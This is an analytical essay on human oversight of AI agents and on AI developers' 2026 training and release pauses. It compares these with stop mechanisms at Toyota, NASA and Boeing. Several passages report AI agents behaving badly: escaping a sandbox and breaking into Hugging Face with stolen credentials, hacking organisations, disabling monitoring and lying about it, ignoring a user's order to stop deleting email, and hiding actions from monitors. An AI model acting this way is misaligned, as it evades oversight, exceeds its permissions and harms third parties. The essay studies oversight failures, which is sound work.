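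A stop button isn't enough by itself, and the worker Shook watched near Detroit in 1995 had one too. Article 14 gives overseers the ability to stop a system, whereas NUMMI obliged its workers to stop the line. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many cases an overseer may have to check in an hour. Most recent studies of overseers concern programmers using coding agents, which generally fall outside the high-risk categories, so the results apply only loosely to a bank employee who checks credit decisions.

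### Amazon's argument

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that many companies overrate keeping a "human in the loop" to approve an agent's actions. People will do a good job at first and then an okay job, he said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until eventually somebody misses a real emergency.

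Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA, but the term fits only loosely. NASA's engineers examined the damage each time before accepting it, whereas a reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless commands may have stopped reading them and so have no opinion about the next one.

Amazon prefers what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Amazon also prohibits destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and grants narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine does not claim that any of these measures is foolproof.

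IBM likewise wants human accountability at every stage of development, and warns that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". Safety managers fear that stop-work pledges will shift blame in the same way. But Amazon's approach doesn't entirely avoid this, because it makes one employee answerable for an agent that may do most of its work while she is busy with something else.

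### How many dangerous commands people catch

The largest test of Brandwine's claim comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result because it makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a practice environment. Once per session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

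About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Brandwine predicted this decline, but he also expected people to do a good job at first, and even in the early group most testers failed to refuse the command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized.

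The testers also had no system of their own to protect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of the bias or none. Developers protecting their own code might therefore have caught more than 13.6%, but probably still less than the automated check did.

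People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. Yan's counts imply that the people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 40% for those who set rules.

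This is partly evidence against Amazon's approach, which also prefers to set limits in advance. But Yan's participants mostly declined to set limits, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Amazon's security staff write outright prohibitions, which Yan's experiment hardly tested.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% may be largely due to how rare the bad actions were. More than a third of the actions in Yan's short session were overreach, so people who read them would often find something to stop. One of Anthropic's testers might approve dozens of harmless commands before seeing the only harmful one. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but if it is right, people will get worse at catching an agent's remaining mistakes as the agent becomes safer.

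### What developers say they do

Two studies surveyed working developers about their habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
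|---|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Often approve at least one type of action without close review | 64% | Wu and colleagues |
| Watch the agent's output and intervene when needed | 57% | Wu and colleagues |
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 34% | Salerno and colleagues |
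| Approve requests by default | 21% | Salerno and colleagues |

Both samples are volunteers describing their own behaviour, and few people like to admit carelessness, so the true figures for inattention are probably higher.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code closely were only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Reviewing the code later doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

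Knowing about the danger did not make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. The result is discouraging because Article 14 relies partly on making overseers aware of their own bias.

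The developers' two main habits, approving requests with little scrutiny and interrupting the agent, can coexist because they involve opposite defaults. An agent that asks for approval halts until somebody lets it continue, as if an assembly line stopped at every station until the worker pressed "go", which a person in a hurry will do. An agent that runs freely while somebody watches continues until that person objects, which is closer to how a worker uses the andon cord. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Records of Claude Code sessions cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users also interrupt more. These users may have concluded that watching for trouble is a better use of their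 attention than approving every step.

Some of them will have stopped watching too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often the same habits did no harm.

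### Checking in a hurry

One of Salerno's interviewees described skipping review under a deadline: "I need to deliver this in 3 hours [...] I'm not going to read anything." This person would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. Another interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also described becoming "more mindless" in a rush.

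Experimental evidence on time pressure is more limited and concerns AI advice, not agents. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase was small but statistically significant (p = 0.017), and more experienced participants relied on the advice less. Greater reliance is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so the result doesn't show how many more of the AI's errors the pathologists accepted.

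Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took more effort.

Dissanayake's laboratory study suggests how an output target might affect checking. Its 36 participants used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each of these tasks when they found and fixed the fault, and 5.8 minutes when they did not. At those rates, a person would complete about 44 or 83 tasks, respectively, in an eight-hour day. A target of 70 a day would leave too little time to work at the slower pace. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the time needed for checking, because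 the 10.8 minutes also include the repair.

None of these studies assigned different deadlines to people supervising agents and counted how often they stopped the agents. That experiment would be easy to run. Employers could learn something similar from their own logs by comparing refusals on ordinary days with refusals just before a release.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon had reason to think about sign-off rules before Brandwine spoke. In March 2026 its retail website had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out or seeing prices. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had drawn from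 an outdated internal wiki, not because of faulty AI-written code.

Amazon then required extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. Jon Iwry, writing for Wharton, reads this as putting humans back in the loop, which seems to contradict what Brandwine said three months later. The two are easier to reconcile if the senior engineers review a modest number of finished changes, while Brandwine meant reviewers who approve every small step. But a review would have prevented the wiki mistake only if the senior engineer knew the page was out of date. Amazon says a person made that mistake, so a button to stop the agent would not have helped.

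Amazon had also disputed an earlier Financial Times report that linked an AI tool to an outage of Cost Explorer, an Amazon cloud service, in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, according to the blog Last Week in AWS. The blog's author mocked the distinction, since somebody had given both the tool and the person using it too much power. If Amazon was right about the access controls, though, the case supports Brandwine's preference for firm limits, because tighter permissions would have worked whether or not anyone was paying attention.

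Neither account shows how much time the engineers had, whether anyone had doubts, or what happened to the number of outages after the new reviews began. If senior engineers kept all their other duties, the reviews would have conflicted with the release schedule as soon as a queue formed.

### What limits would miss

The best argument for keeping a named person in charge is that she knows what she wanted. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A list of forbidden actions can stop an agent from deleting a database, but can't easily prevent the agent from competently building the wrong thing. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project,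 and it changed others too without exceeding its permissions.

People seem better at judging plans than at vetting commands. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts. These rates suggest that users read the plans, which are far fewer than the commands and can be compared with what the user intended. The rates don't measure skill, because most commands are harmless and many rejected plans are probably just not to the user's taste.

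Iwry would require senior review wherever an AI-assisted change could affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its figures on human reviewers. Brandwine himself points out that people, unlike agents, fear losing their jobs or going to jail, which is another reason to keep a person responsible.

However, fear of consequences helps only if the person can see the fault. Amazon's logs make it easier to trace a failure to the employee behind an agent, which should make her more careful when she has doubts. But in Dissanayake's study, participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, and they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it.

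### The overseer's job and the assembly worker's

An assembly worker who pulls the cord risks falling further behind an output target, and so does a developer who stops to read what an agent is doing. One of Salerno's interviewees said that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Stopping is easier for the developer in one respect, because pausing a single agent doesn't leave 30 colleagues idle, but she may still feel pressure from her colleagues. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working.

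People do stop agents when they expect to deal with the consequences of a mistake themselves. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) finds that users sometimes took over before anything had gone wrong to prevent an error they could not undo, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat. Employees have less reason to step in when their agent's mistakes cause problems for another department.

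An overseer of an AI agent has more trouble knowing when to stop it than a Toyota worker, who can compare each car with standardised work. An agent may reach the same result by a different route each time, so an unfamiliar step isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, and finished work can look fine but be wrong. In Dissanayake's study, participants succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts at a hidden fault when the previous task had failed visibly, but in only one of 11 when a faultless task had come in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the warning from the visible failure seems to have worn off quickly. An agreed plan gives the overseer something closer to a standard, and many of the developers Wu surveyed wanted the agent to check in when it departed from one.

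AI agents also differ from an assembly line in speed. At Toyota, a team leader can usually reach the station before the car leaves it, but an agent can finish deleting a folder before anyone has read the first line on the screen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which the chance to intervene passed before anyone could act, and others in which the agent received the user's objection but the user did not regain control. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. For actions that fast, a cord is useful only if the agent has to wait before doing anything irreversible.

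An overseer also has nobody to call. When an agent asks for permission, it is in effect pulling the cord, and the overseer is the team leader who must respond. She may get hundreds of these calls in a session, almost none of them about a real problem, while she has her own work to finish. Harada warned against putting team leaders in that position. Some NUMMI group leaders cancelled pulls without looking at the car, and a developer who approves a command without reading it is doing the same thing.

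Claude Code's automated check handles most actions itself, so the user gets fewer requests for approval. After it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then something unusual has probably happened, so the request deserves her attention, but she may have spent the past hour on other work and have to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do. Of the people in these accounts, Amazon's senior engineers come closest to being a second person she could ask, provided someone has left them time to answer.

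## AI developers' rules for halting training and release

An employee who supervises an AI agent can interrupt it, but only the company that makes the underlying model can halt the model's training or hold back its release. Some of these companies have written their own rules for when to do so. They also compete with one another, so the executives who apply a stop rule have a lot to lose by stopping, and they can rewrite the rule if it becomes too burdensome.

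### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a dangerous weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As at Toyota, work would stop by default unless somebody had dealt with the problem.

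Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

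Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

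*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. They have a point, because a promise to stop matters only when stopping hurts the developer, and anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals would compete. But Anthropic repealed its rule openly, whereas NASA kept its launch constraint in force and waived it before every flight. Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. Outsiders would have found that much harder to notice.

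Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

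Neither promise covers a close race against a rival whose safety measures are poor or unknown, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. In that case, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

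In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each remaining workload before letting it resume, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

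On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy similar to Anthropic's, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The written threshold slowed the project before anyone had caught the model doing harm, although Congress and the press were already watching when OpenAI applied it.

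On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not say who had ordered the pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the decision, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements described in its *Path to Astra*.

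Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. OpenAI could stop part of its work without stopping the rest, much as Toyota could after it divided its assembly lines into segments. Even so, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

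On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. This is compatible with the 14 August statement, because Anthropic paused particular environments and not whole models, but some of those environments were probably already on hold when it made that statement.

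Anthropic resumed most of this training after adding a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour, to the environments. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also let outside testers resume under new containment and monitoring rules. A critical post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, says the training pause was smaller than OpenAI's. That is probably right, though Anthropic gave few details to measure it by.

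### A second escape and a shelved release

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered all its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

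OpenAI closed the escape route the model had used and searched for others, as a good plant does after a stop. But a second escape only about two months after the first suggests that the summer's repairs left a lot undone.

Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to the restart, which the company announced only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that examine AI systems, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

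During the September pause, OpenAI also halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns that the company's researchers raised. Of all the halts in 2026, this one is closest to workers pulling the cord and managers accepting the stop. KTVU doesn't say how many researchers objected, whether they asked for a halt, or what would have to change before OpenAI released the model.

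### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment (training that makes a model behave as intended) than it could yet provide. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

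Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, not as something the Responsible Scaling Policy required. Anthropic had argued in February that it could not promise to hold back alone, but nine months later it held back alone. That is encouraging, but Anthropic could also choose to stop delaying, and a promise would matter most when it would rather not wait.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the delay set Anthropic back. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and the model might not have been ready in November anyway. However, Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A company that was merely behind schedule would be unlikely to do that.

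The same essay introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, nobody has to raise an alarm to trigger it. Boeing's "move ready" rule similarly holds an aircraft in place without a mechanic having to ask. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands for new models. If so, delivery pressure weakened the rule before anyone used it. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

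### Employees who can pause a run

As far as the published accounts show, management made the decision in every one of these cases. But OpenAI has given some of its staff a rule that looks much more like an andon. Automated monitors check its models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they should pause even if they are unsure whether there is a danger.

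A person still has to pause OpenAI's run, whereas Toyota's line stops if the team leader never comes. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something, so an agent could keep running for an hour before the pause. The company wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. After studying the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI estimated that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day beforehand. It has not said how often the system pages anyone, or how many pages have led to a pause.

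An alert goes out only if the monitor detects something. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Attacks are harder to detect than the broken threads that stopped Sakichi Toyoda's loom, because an attack can be concealed. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring while carrying out a task, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

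### Employees who can only object

Most employees of these companies can report a problem but not stop the work. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, offers a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. The company must investigate promptly and update its board every quarter. These are sensible ways to reduce employees' fear of reporting and, to a lesser extent, their sense that it is futile. But the channel is for breaches of the policy, so when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, employees lost one of their strongest grounds for complaint.

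In October OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three deny leaking anything confidential and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

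The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, colleagues may conclude that speaking up is risky, as Morrison and Milliken would predict, because they saw people who had raised safety concerns lose their jobs. Korbak, who was on the team working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, says former colleagues are now afraid both to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns, though he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI could reduce this fear without conceding anything about the dismissals by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an auditor, as he has asked.

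Employees have also acted together. In July more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI was developing faster than anyone's ability to understand, oversee or control it. The figure comes from 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. Wang had signed a letter that summer, apparently this one, calling for an international effort to slow development. Parker and Slaughter would have approved, since a company cannot single out 1,300 people as easily as one. But the signatories asked others to slow down and did not stop any work themselves.

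By September, Amodei and Altman had both endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter may have helped persuade them, though Hindustan Times dates their support to the weeks after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

### Outside evaluators and the Kill Switch bill

An outsider who works inside the company might speak more freely than an employee. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems, but told its own employees not to share some information, such as model architectures. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood also had limits, and METR said the company had redacted some of its findings.

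These evaluators can find faults that the company has missed, as the OpenAI pilot showed, but none of the accounts mentions any power to halt a training run. The evaluators are more like Boeing's inspectors, who could refuse to accept the rivets while the aircraft kept moving. They also depend on staff to tell them where to look, and The Hans India quotes Wang as worrying that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

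A bill before the U.S. Congress would give the government the power to halt AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents.

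A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, or about $1.4 million a day. For the smallest of them, the maximum penalty would be roughly 15 times the model's daily revenue, which should be enough to make them comply. According to the same article, the department could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, but most of the halts in 2026 concerned models still in training or testing, so this power might not have applied to them.

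The bill would do little to help an engineer who has doubts, because a cabinet secretary would act on reports from the companies. Someone inside a company would still have to notice the problem and be willing to write it down.

### Weeks instead of seconds

The halts of 2026 show that companies competing fiercely can stop important work and survive. Two companies did so in the same summer, with no sign of an agreement between them, so competition evidently constrained them less than Anthropic's February argument implied. But the summer pauses and the 11-day pause in September were largely responses to break-ins or escapes, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as risky. Only Astra's slowdown, the shelved release and Anthropic's November delay had other triggers.

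They are much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary employee could stop anything. The public hears about halts that companies announce or reporters uncover, but seldom about an engineer who asked for a pause and was politely refused. Ed Pierson's request to Boeing became public because he gave Congress his emails.

A stop also sets an AI company back far more than it does a carmaker. In the earlier example, Toyota lost about one car by stopping the line for a minute. Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. No company would let one engineer impose that delay on a mere suspicion, though a suspicion is all a Toyota worker needs to stop the line.

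An AI developer could let an engineer stop a single training run. Toyota shortened its line segments partly because workers felt guilty about stopping the work of so many strangers, and OpenAI now isolates its research workloads from one another for security. If that isolation also lets a team pause one run without disturbing the others, more people could be given the authority to do so. Executives would still make decisions about whole models, and they have their own fears. Anthropic's executives have also had public shareholders to consider since the company's stock-market debut in November.

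The other big difference is how stopping affects the risk from rivals. When Toyota stops a line, nobody else's cars become more dangerous. If Anthropic is right, a careful developer that stops may leave the most powerful systems to less careful ones. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, none will ever stop. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. To slow development, he wants a federal law that binds every American developer, with mandatory testing and a regulator that can block the release of a model it finds too dangerous.
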